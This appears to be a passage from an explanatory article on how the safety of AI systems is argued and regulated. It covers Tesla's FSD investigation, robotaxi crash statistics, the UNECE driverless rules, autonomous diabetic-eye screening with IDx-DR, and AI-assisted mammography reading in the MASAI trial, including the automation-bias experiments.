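NHTSA's next letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026), asks for much of what a safety case would contain. Tesla must state which visibility conditions its system cannot recognise, how far it can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to alert the driver after the view is first obscured. Tesla must also supply the monitor's counts of correct and false alarms and the number of training examples showing fog, glare or dust. The letter also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and requests the background to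 an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us".

Tesla's public statements are part of the inquiry because they affect what drivers expect. NHTSA quotes a post by Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether this matches the system's capabilities. SMIRK's developers, by contrast, specified a narrow ODD and tested within it. If a company tells customers that its system works everywhere, they have little reason to take over when fog appears, and in practice only the monitor limits the conditions in which the system operates.

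Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. The analysis was still under way in October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reported that it covered about 3.2 million cars. A separate investigation into traffic violations covers 2.9 million cars with FSD, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths found in heavily redacted federal filings. Those crashes may not add to the nine, since a system can also be engaged in a fatal crash in clear weather.

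Nine crashes among millions of cars don't give a failure rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles its cars have driven in fog or glare. NHTSA also suspects that Tesla may have missed some crashes because of gaps in its data. In the nine crashes, the perception function and its monitor repeatedly failed together. They may well have failed for the same reason, since a monitor that relies on the cameras is also impaired when the cameras can't see.

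### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Such investigations begin after someone has been hurt. Companies that run driverless taxis can also compare their crash rates with those of human drivers if their cars have driven enough miles.

US roads have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet must cover 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below that level. A single fatal crash raises the requirement to about 470 million miles. To show that its rate is below half the human rate, the fleet must cover 600 million miles without a fatal crash.

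Even a very safe fleet could easily fail the 300-million-mile test. Suppose its true rate is one fatal crash per 500 million miles, one-fifth of the human average. It would average 0.6 fatal crashes per 300 million miles. The probability of having none over that distance is e^(−0.6), or about 55%, so the fleet would fail the test nearly half the time.

Smaller mileage totals prove little about safety, as Uber's testing in Tempe shows. Uber's test cars had completed the 11.2-mile route of the crash about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. Even if none of those trips had involved a death, the upper bound on the cars' fatality rate would have been more than 500 times the human rate.

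Injuries are far more frequent. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had about three injury crashes in its first 7.14 million miles without a human driver. Human drivers would have had about 20, based on a benchmark of 2.8 per million miles for the same cities. With so few crashes, chance could have a large effect on the result. If the benchmark is exactly right, three crashes are compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from 56% to 97%, and even 56% would be a substantial improvement.

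### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers more driving, with 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025 with nobody behind the wheel. The researchers built the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures, matched to the places and types of road where Waymo operated. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and sorted both sets of crashes into 11 types.

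The study compared three outcomes: crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag deployed, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. Waymo's overall rate was significantly lower for all three. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and airbag crashes were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Human Progress, a website that summarised the study, lists reductions in injury crashes of 92% for pedestrians and 82% each for cyclists and motorcyclists.

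Waymo has since published figures for 170 million miles. Pulse 2.0's *Waymo* gives reductions of 92% for pedestrians, 85% for cyclists and 81% for motorcyclists. Their similarity to the earlier figures is encouraging, but the new total presumably includes the earlier miles, so a third of the data would be the same. The later figures are the company's own and have not been peer reviewed.

Waymo's employees wrote the peer-reviewed study and the company supplied the mileage, which is a reason for caution, although the crash reports are public and outsiders can repeat the analysis. The choice of benchmark matters more. Police records miss many minor human crashes, which biases the comparison against Waymo. But even when the comparison is matched by place and road type, a taxi fleet can differ from private drivers in its hours, exact routes and weather. A benchmark error of 10% or 20% would hardly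 affect a 90% reduction, but it would matter for any crash type where the difference is small.

The evidence does not yet show whether robotaxis cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national average rate, human drivers would have about 0.6 fatal crashes in 56.7 million miles, so a fleet with none over that distance would prove almost nothing. Over 170 million miles they would have 1.7, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have an 18% chance of having none. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has made this objection to claims that robotaxis already save lives. Fewer deaths are a reasonable expectation where serious injuries have fallen, but this remains an inference, because a rare software error that kills someone without causing many minor crashes first would not show up in the injury figures.

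Pooling the miles also assumes that one system drove them all. Waymo updated its software during the period, so the result is an average over many versions, and a new release could be worse than earlier ones without changing that average much. The rate may also differ in a new city. Pulse 2.0 reports that serious-injury rates were below the human benchmark in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. This is some evidence that the result would hold in other cities, but none of these four has snowy winters.

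The figures also apply to the whole vehicle. Waymo's cars combine cameras with lidar and radar, so a low crash rate does not show how often a network missed someone whom another sensor detected. The result is not evidence that a camera-only system would be safe.

### Safety cases that continue after launch

Neither crash investigations nor mileage can establish that a new driverless system is safe before it goes on the road. UL 4600 therefore requires a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Koopman led the drafting of the standard, which the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. It lists topics that the safety case must address but sets no minimum mileage, road test or maximum error rate. The developer must choose and justify the criteria, and an independent assessor checks the safety case.

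UL 4600 also requires developers to keep testing the argument in operation through safety performance indicators, which measure whether a particular claim still holds. For Uber's car, one indicator could have been how often a tracked object changed its label within five seconds. The test fleet produced this information every day, and a high count would have revealed the weakness without anyone being hurt. Developers are more likely to think of such an indicator if they have written down the assumption that labels are stable.

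The United Nations took a similar approach on 24 June 2026, when its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must use a safety case and a safety management system to show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft took about ten years and does not prescribe a single performance figure.

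The rules are in two legal texts because countries admit cars to the market in different ways. The UN Regulation is for countries such as Japan and EU members, whose authorities approve a vehicle type before sale. The Global Technical Regulation also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but each country must still put it into national law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed technical regulation, lists tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring and reporting after launch. Japan's representative explained at a March session, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, that the drafts rely more on these processes than on strict pass/fail criteria.

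This flexibility allows the rules to cover very different vehicles, but it leaves much to the judgment of the authority that reviews the safety case. Two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence on a pedestrian detector, because the rules set no limit on missed pedestrians.

The date the rules take effect is also unclear. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026. Governments normally have six months to object to a new UN Regulation before it enters into force, so early 2027 seems more likely for the UN Regulation. Stefano Ammirati of the international motoring federation FIA, in its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, welcomed the two regulations as the start of an evolving framework and cautioned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

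## Medicine: eye screening without a clinician

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. More than 24,000 people in the United States lose vision to it each year. Treatment works best when doctors find the disease early, but *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of patients with diabetes follow the recommended schedule of eye examinations.

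IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, moves this examination into the family doctor's clinic. A member of staff photographs the patient's eyes, and software decides whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine to work without a clinician's interpretation. The manufacturer discussed numerical accuracy targets for IDx-DR with the FDA and fixed them in advance, whereas the new UN rules for driverless vehicles set no limit on missed pedestrians.

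### From photographs to a referral

The operator of IDx-DR takes two photographs of each eye and sends them to a server. One algorithm, which serves as the system's runtime monitor, checks their focus, exposure, colour and field of view. If the photographs fail, the operator can make up to three attempts, then widen the patient's pupils with eyedrops and make up to three more.

If the photographs pass, separate detectors search them for known signs of the disease, such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits. Most of the detectors are neural networks. Another learned algorithm combines their outputs into a single recommendation for the patient. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, the recommendation is either to see an eye specialist or to repeat the screening in 12 months.

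Eye doctors have a definition of "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy, whereas the developers of pedestrian detectors have no complete definition of a pedestrian. A patient meets the eye doctors' definition at level 35 or above on an established severity scale, or with macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina. The manufacturer therefore knows what the software has to find, although experts can still disagree about a particular photograph.

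### Intended use, risk class and risk management

The manufacturer of a medical device must state the device's intended use, which covers what it does, who operates it and on which patients. This is roughly the medical counterpart of an operational design domain. IDx-DR is intended for adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy, and the FDA authorised it for use with one camera, the Topcon NW400. It is not intended to detect other eye diseases. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR gave six of them a negative result. Those results were correct for the intended use, but a patient could easily take them to mean that their eyes were healthy.

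The intended use also helps determine the risk class, which sets how much regulatory control a device needs. The United States has three classes, and FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* places IDx-DR in the middle one, Class II. The European Union has four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III), and *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) lists the system as IIa. A competing system, EyeArt, is in the stricter class IIb, according to *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading* (2025), but it also detects two other eye diseases.

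Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, manufacturers estimate how likely each harm is and how severe it would be, then reduce the risk. They first try to make the design safer, then add protective measures, and finally provide warnings and training. They compare the remaining risk with criteria they have set themselves, because the standard contains no numerical limits. If a risk is still too high and they cannot practicably reduce it further, they may weigh it against the medical benefit. They must also keep collecting information once the device is in use.

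The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, names three main risks: missed disease, false alarms and poor-quality photographs. The required measures include clinical testing, hazard analysis, operator training, warnings, and a protocol for deciding which later software changes need a new submission.

### The trial

Between January and July 2017, ten primary care clinics enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Partway through, the investigators began to recruit people with high blood sugar to find enough cases of the disease. IDx, the company Abràmoff founded, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the images and results from the company until the end.

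At the same visit, a certified photographer used a different camera to take a second set of pictures, which were stereoscopic and covered more than twice as much of the retina. The photographer also made a scan that measures retinal thickness. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without seeing IDx-DR's results. The trial treated their majority grade as the correct answer, or reference standard.

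Of the 892 participants who completed all procedures, 40 had no complete reference grading and 33 received no diagnosis from IDx-DR because of poor image quality. The accuracy figures come from the remaining 819.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 85% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 82.5% |
| Patients with usable images | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% | – |

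The targets were less demanding than they appear, because the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5% to succeed. The results comfortably ruled out both. They did not show with 95% confidence that the sensitivity is above 85%, because the confidence interval begins at 81.8%.

Because 40 reference gradings were missing, Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case in which IDx-DR was wrong about all 40. Sensitivity fell to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%, both still above the lower limits.

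IDx-DR missed 25 of the 198 patients with the disease. It found everyone at level 43 or higher on the severity scale, including all 16 patients with the most advanced form. Most of the patients it missed had milder disease, where a delay does less harm. The main exception was central macular oedema, where IDx-DR missed three of the 19 cases that the retinal scans revealed.

The trial also gives stronger statistical evidence than its size suggests, because each of the 819 results comes from a different person, whereas SMIRK's tests used only three human figures. Patients at the same clinic did share its staff and camera, however. The FDA's conditions for devices of this type bar manufacturers from treating several samples from one patient as independent without good reason.

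### What happens to 1,000 patients

The number of people a screening test misses depends on how common the disease is. Of the 500 participants with full results who joined without the special recruitment, 97 (about 19%) had more than mild disease. The table applies the trial's results to 1,000 patients at a prevalence of 20%, and at 10% for comparison. It assumes that unusable photographs are equally common in patients with and without the disease.

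| Prevalence | Disease found | Disease missed | Referred needlessly | No diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 168 | 25 | 71 | 39 |
| 10% | 84 | 12 | 80 | 39 |

At 20% prevalence, the confidence intervals range from 17 to 35 missed patients and from 56 to 90 needless referrals. At 10% prevalence, almost half of the patients with a positive result do not have the disease, even though the software is just as accurate.

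The FDA accepted 25 missed patients in 1,000, a rate that would be alarming for an emergency brake, because a false negative in eye screening delays treatment but does not cause immediate injury. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screening may find it, and patients should see an eye specialist regularly anyway. A false positive leads to an examination the patient was already due to have. The FDA concluded that the probable benefits of finding more disease in primary care outweighed these risks.

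A weakness of this reasoning is that it relies on people coming back, and fewer than half keep to their examination schedule. Repeating the test immediately would not help much, because the software would probably miss the same people again. In a separate study for the FDA, operators put 24 participants through the whole procedure ten times each, and for 23 of them every usable set of photographs gave the same result. A repeat after a year is more useful because the disease may have reached a stage that the software detects reliably.

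IDx-DR should be compared with the care that patients would otherwise receive. For someone who would have had no examination, even an imperfect test is an improvement. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which eye doctors who examined patients directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, as judged on the same severity scale. Those studies involved other patients, so they do not prove that IDx-DR is better than a doctor, but they make its detection rate of 87% look more acceptable.

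The manufacturer also accepts contractual liability in place of the clinicians, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) describes as exceptional.

### Why the trial included the staff and the camera

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had achieved a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection of photographs, ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons for the difference. The laboratory readers had judged the same flat photographs as the software, so neither could see swelling that only a stereoscopic picture reveals. Primary care staff also took poorer photographs than experts do, and the trial selected its patients less narrowly than laboratory studies tend to.

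Testing the network on stored photographs would not have measured these effects. The trial's operators had never photographed an eye and received only four hours of training. About 65% of participants needed one set of photographs, and the rest needed one to five repeats. Almost a quarter needed eyedrops. The figure of 96% with usable images therefore reflects the whole procedure, including the repeats and the drops.

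Hunfeld and colleagues used IDx-DR on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021, without dilating pupils or allowing staff to retake photographs that the software had rejected. Only 63.4% of patients received a diagnosis, which is close to the share of trial participants who succeeded at the first attempt. The software rejected the photographs of 26.1%, and staff could not obtain a full set for the other 10.5%.

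The hospital's patients also differed from those in the trial. They were between 8 and 92 years old, and some had already been treated for retinopathy. Staff photographed some of them with a camera other than the one the FDA had authorised. The study is therefore a poor test of IDx-DR within its American intended use, though it illustrates well how much the result depends on that use.

Among patients who received a grade, IDx-DR rated the disease as more severe than the examining eye doctor did in 41% of cases and less severe in 4.8%. Some of the higher grades may reflect disease that the doctors overlooked, but specialists who graded the same photographs also gave lower grades than IDx-DR. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) found a similar tendency in EyeArt and attributes it to a design that prioritizes avoiding missed disease. Overgrading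 does not always lead to a needless referral, because the American rules do not require one for a healthy patient whom the software grades as mild.

### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, whose answer could take ten weeks. Google had developed a network that could in principle give a result in under ten minutes with more than 90% accuracy.

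*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines how the system affected work in 11 Thai clinics, based on observation and interviews with nurses. Google measured the system's accuracy in a parallel study.

The developers had trained the network on high-quality photographs and set it to reject poor ones. The nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients with rejected images then had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid time off. Some nurses believed the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes, and they spent time retaking or editing them.

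Clinics also had to upload the photographs over the internet. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, which limited how many patients a clinic could screen in a day. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

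A test of the network's accuracy would have shown none of this. In the parallel study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening retinopathy. The clinics referred 31.5% of the 7,651 patients, including those with unusable images or poor eyesight. Retina specialists checked every image as a precaution, so the study does not show how safe the system would have been on its own.

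Because of what they saw, the researchers changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed each rejected photograph together with the patient's records before deciding on a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients the journey but took up the time of specialists, who are in short supply in Thailand. When the AI system did work, nurses could tell patients about a positive result at once and refer them sooner.

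### When the software gives no answer

The safe state for an eye-screening system is to withhold a diagnosis and send the patient to a specialist. In the trial, IDx-DR rejected the photographs of 33 patients, ten of whom had the disease. If every rejection leads to a referral, the share of diseased patients who are sent to a specialist rises slightly, from 87.4% to 88.0%, while the share of healthy patients who avoid a needless referral falls from 89.5% to 86.3%.

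This is a modest drawback at a rejection rate of 4%, but the rate is often much higher. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) examined Google's system at 45 sites. The system could not grade 20.9% of 4,537 patients for retinopathy, compared with 13.1% for human graders. It therefore withheld a diagnosis from at least 350 patients whose photographs a person could have graded.

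The share of unusable photographs can be even higher in primary care. In a study by Temple University in Philadelphia, presented in 2024 and reported by The Hospitalist, 42.5% of photographs from primary care were unusable, compared with 14.5% from eye clinics. Some showed an eyelid or the curtains. All the operators had received training, so a single course may not be enough. In the German study, the share of one medical student's cases that were rejected fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a break of more than six months.

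Rejections are also more common among people who especially need an examination. In Germany, staff could not obtain a full set of photographs for 37% of patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, compared with 10.5% of all patients. Cataracts, small pupils and old age also made failure more likely. The FDA therefore requires a warning that a patient without a result, even after eyedrops, may have sight-threatening retinopathy and should see a specialist. Withholding a result is the software's safe state, but it does not protect a patient whom the clinic simply sends home. At Temple, only 58% of primary care patients attended follow-up appointments, compared with 80% in the eye clinics.

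A system that rejects almost no photographs can be more dangerous. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) tested one at a public health centre in India. Human graders could not grade 50 of the 686 eyes, 21 of which had cataracts, but the software rejected only four of the 686. Its sensitivity was 78.9% for retinopathy that needs a referral and only 26.5% for macular oedema. The graders' assessments suggest that the software gave confident answers on some photographs that were too poor to diagnose from.

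Many published accuracy figures exclude eyes without usable images. *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions* (2026), a Chinese study, excluded 99 of its 1,847 patients from analysis because they had not completed the photographs, and then another 104 eyes because the images were poor. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) found that AI screening makes patients more likely to attend a follow-up appointment. However, the studies it reviewed lacked data on ungradable images, so it could not estimate how many patients had dropped out of screening at that point.

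Newer equipment may reduce rejections. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings* (2026) reports that AEYE-DS, a system for handheld cameras, gave a result for more than 99% of patients in its trials, with a sensitivity of 92 to 93%. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026) tested a system in Liberia that needs no internet connection and so would avoid the delays seen in Thailand. That study was done in a single hospital department with few cases of the disease, and it assessed accuracy only on photographs good enough to grade.

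## Medicine: reading mammograms alongside radiologists

IDx-DR's answer can go to the patient without anyone checking it. But in breast cancer screening, a radiologist usually makes the final decision, and the software influences it. Safety therefore depends on both the radiologist and the software. A network with excellent test results can do harm if radiologists trust it too much.

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, because a single reader can overlook a cancer. Breast radiologists are scarce in many countries, so replacing some of these readings with software is attractive. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether this is safe.

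### How MASAI divided the work

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to either standard double reading or reading with Transpara, a commercial AI system, between April 2021 and December 2022. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, about 92% of the total, and two radiologists read the 7.2% that scored 10.

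The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists had instructions to read the images before switching the marks on. If a score was in the top 1%, they were supposed to recall the woman, meaning call her back for more tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting.

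The software failed to analyse 342 examinations, which then received standard double reading. This safe state requires one extra reading, whereas IDx-DR's patients need another appointment if the software produces no result.

Sixteen radiologists took part. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read, so that the better readers would not all end up in one group. Eleven read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and all but two had over five years' experience. Although the trial included a very large number of women, it therefore shows little about how the procedure would work with inexperienced readers.

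### More cancers found with fewer readings

The table combines Hernström and colleagues' results with later figures from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings.

| Outcome | With AI | Double reading | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | – |
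| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

With AI, the radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, with AI (31) than without it (40), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

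The benefit seems to have grown during the trial. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the increase in detection among the first 80,033 women was about 20%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists became used to the system and perhaps trusted it more.

### Why interval cancers are the safety outcome

Doctors do not biopsy women whose mammograms look normal, so nobody knows at the time of screening which cancers the readers missed. Some of these later appear as interval cancers, often because the woman notices a symptom. Counting only the cancers found at screening would leave out interval cancers. It could also make a system look better than it is, because some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, and treating them is harmful.

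MASAI's primary outcome was therefore the interval cancer rate, with a planned non-inferiority test. The AI procedure would pass if the trial could rule out a rate more than 20% above that of double reading. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18% above the double-reading rate, so the procedure passed narrowly. The best estimate is a 12% reduction, but the interval also includes no change, so the trial does not prove that AI prevents interval cancers.

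A 20% increase would mean about 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000 women, or one more for roughly every 2,800 women. The investigators based this limit on how current practice performs, not on an absolute tolerable hazard rate. SMIRK's developers had no comparable benchmark for their 7% limit on missed pedestrians.

The rates correspond to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. With AI, the radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The next screening round should help settle this, because it should find fewer cancers if the radiologists mostly found them earlier.

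The same uncertainty affects the trial's sensitivity, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, so finding harmless cancers also raises it.

Interval cancers are also an imprecise measure of how well radiologists read mammograms. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 31%. They found none in the other 69%, perhaps because the cancer was not yet visible. If the share is similar in Sweden, an 18% rise in interval cancers could mean that the number of visible cancers radiologists overlooked rose by nearly 60%. The non-inferiority limit therefore allows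 a larger decline in reading quality than it appears to, although nothing in MASAI's results suggests that reading became worse.

### What radiologists do when the software is wrong

MASAI measured how well radiologists and Transpara performed together, but did not isolate what happened when Transpara was wrong. Laboratory experiments can isolate this because researchers can choose the errors. Such experiments have found strong automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions.

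In Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
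|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the finding.

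The radiologists in the experiment never read the mammograms without suggestions, an important limitation that Diagnostic Imaging also reports. Some of the difference could therefore come from harder cases. A radiologist can also choose the wrong category without missing a cancer.

A British experiment addressed both points. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026, *Automation bias in action*) asked ten readers from the national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI product. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often.

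However, the readers did not simply copy the software. On 14 healthy cases where the AI had marked something suspicious, their specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious without AI, but only two with it. The AI's highest suspicion score for that mammogram was 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

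The software was wrong in almost half of the test cases, far more often than a screening programme would tolerate, and all the readers did the unaided round first. The 39% is therefore not an estimate of sensitivity in routine screening, and the researchers call for caution in interpreting this pilot study. The study is still better evidence of automation bias than the German experiment, because it compares each reader's results with and without the software.

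These findings are compatible with MASAI's, because readers' average performance can improve with AI even if they become worse at catching the cancers it misses. Suppose an AI system misses 10 out of 100 cancers. By Taib and colleagues' figures, a reader would find about seven of those ten without the AI but only four with it. The AI would make up for this if it helped the reader find at least three more of the other 90. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, an experiment with 150 examinations, reported better average accuracy with AI.

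### When a reader counts as a safeguard

A safety case might claim that a radiologist will catch what the software misses. The calculation behind such a claim is:

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(reader misses, given that the AI missed)

The reader's ordinary miss rate is the wrong value for the last factor because using it assumes that the reader and the software make errors independently. Some cancers are hard for both to detect, and the reader can become less careful when the software flags nothing. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, this factor rose from 29% without AI to 61% with it, so the reader was about half as likely to catch the error.

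MASAI's procedure deliberately made the readers depend on the software. Hernström and colleagues wanted to create a "beneficial bias": knowing the score would make radiologists less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk examinations and less likely to miss cancers on high-risk ones. But when Transpara gives a cancer a low score, that one error leaves the examination with a single radiologist, who expects to find nothing and sees no suspicious area marked by the software. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard vision researcher quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that people miss more cases as the disease becomes rarer among the images they search, which is a further concern for examinations that software has sorted as low-risk.

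Radiologists are a much better safeguard against false alarms, because they can examine what the software flags. In MASAI, they recalled only 38.9% of the women whose examinations scored in the top 1%.

A human reader protects against cancers the software misses only to the extent that they still find those cancers when it shows nothing. Developers need to test this on cases that the software gets wrong. A trial such as MASAI can justify a whole procedure without separating the software's errors from the reader's, but the result may not hold for less experienced readers or other software. The distracted operator in Uber's Tempe crash is a more extreme example of a human failing to catch a software error.

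Screening programmes can also keep the readers' judgements independent. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set threshold, the examination went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this outperformed conventional reading. This design avoids automation bias during the initial reading, but two people still read every examination, so it doesn't achieve MASAI's main saving.

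Showing the AI's answer only after a first reading does not seem to be enough to stop radiologists from following its mistakes. In an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in 36.1% of cases when they saw them at the start, and changed a correct answer to the wrong one in 33.9% when they saw them after a first reading, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. AuntMinnieEurope also reports that heatmaps of the image areas behind a recommendation roughly halved both figures, to 17.8% and 17.2%. Heatmaps may help less when the software misses a cancer, because it then has little to highlight.

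### Changing the software after approval

MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, and the manufacturer has since released newer versions. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7 with version 2.1 on past examinations. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. The share of interval cancers given the top score hardly changed, at 44.5% and 45.0%.

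Under MASAI's rules, the update would cut the share of these screen-detected cancers that only one radiologist reads from 12.9% to 6.5%. This is probably an improvement, but it also changes the radiologists' work in ways the trial did not measure. For example, they might become less careful with mammograms that score low as the software gets better.

If manufacturers had to apply for approval before every update, patients would wait longer for improvements. If they never had to, the evidence behind the original approval could soon be out of date. The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes in its original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), its final guidance for AI-enabled devices, recommends that a plan contain:

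- a description of the planned modifications;
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers labelling and quality-system duties, and when a change still needs a new submission.

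A manufacturer might plan to retrain a mammography network on images from another make of X-ray machine. The plan could specify a set of examinations kept out of training, the lowest acceptable sensitivity, and what happens if the new version falls short. Where screening follows a procedure like MASAI's, the plan should also limit how much the share of examinations scored 10 may change, because that share determines how many women get a second reader. Testing the network alone would not show whether radiologists respond differently to the new version, so a larger change might need another study with radiologists.

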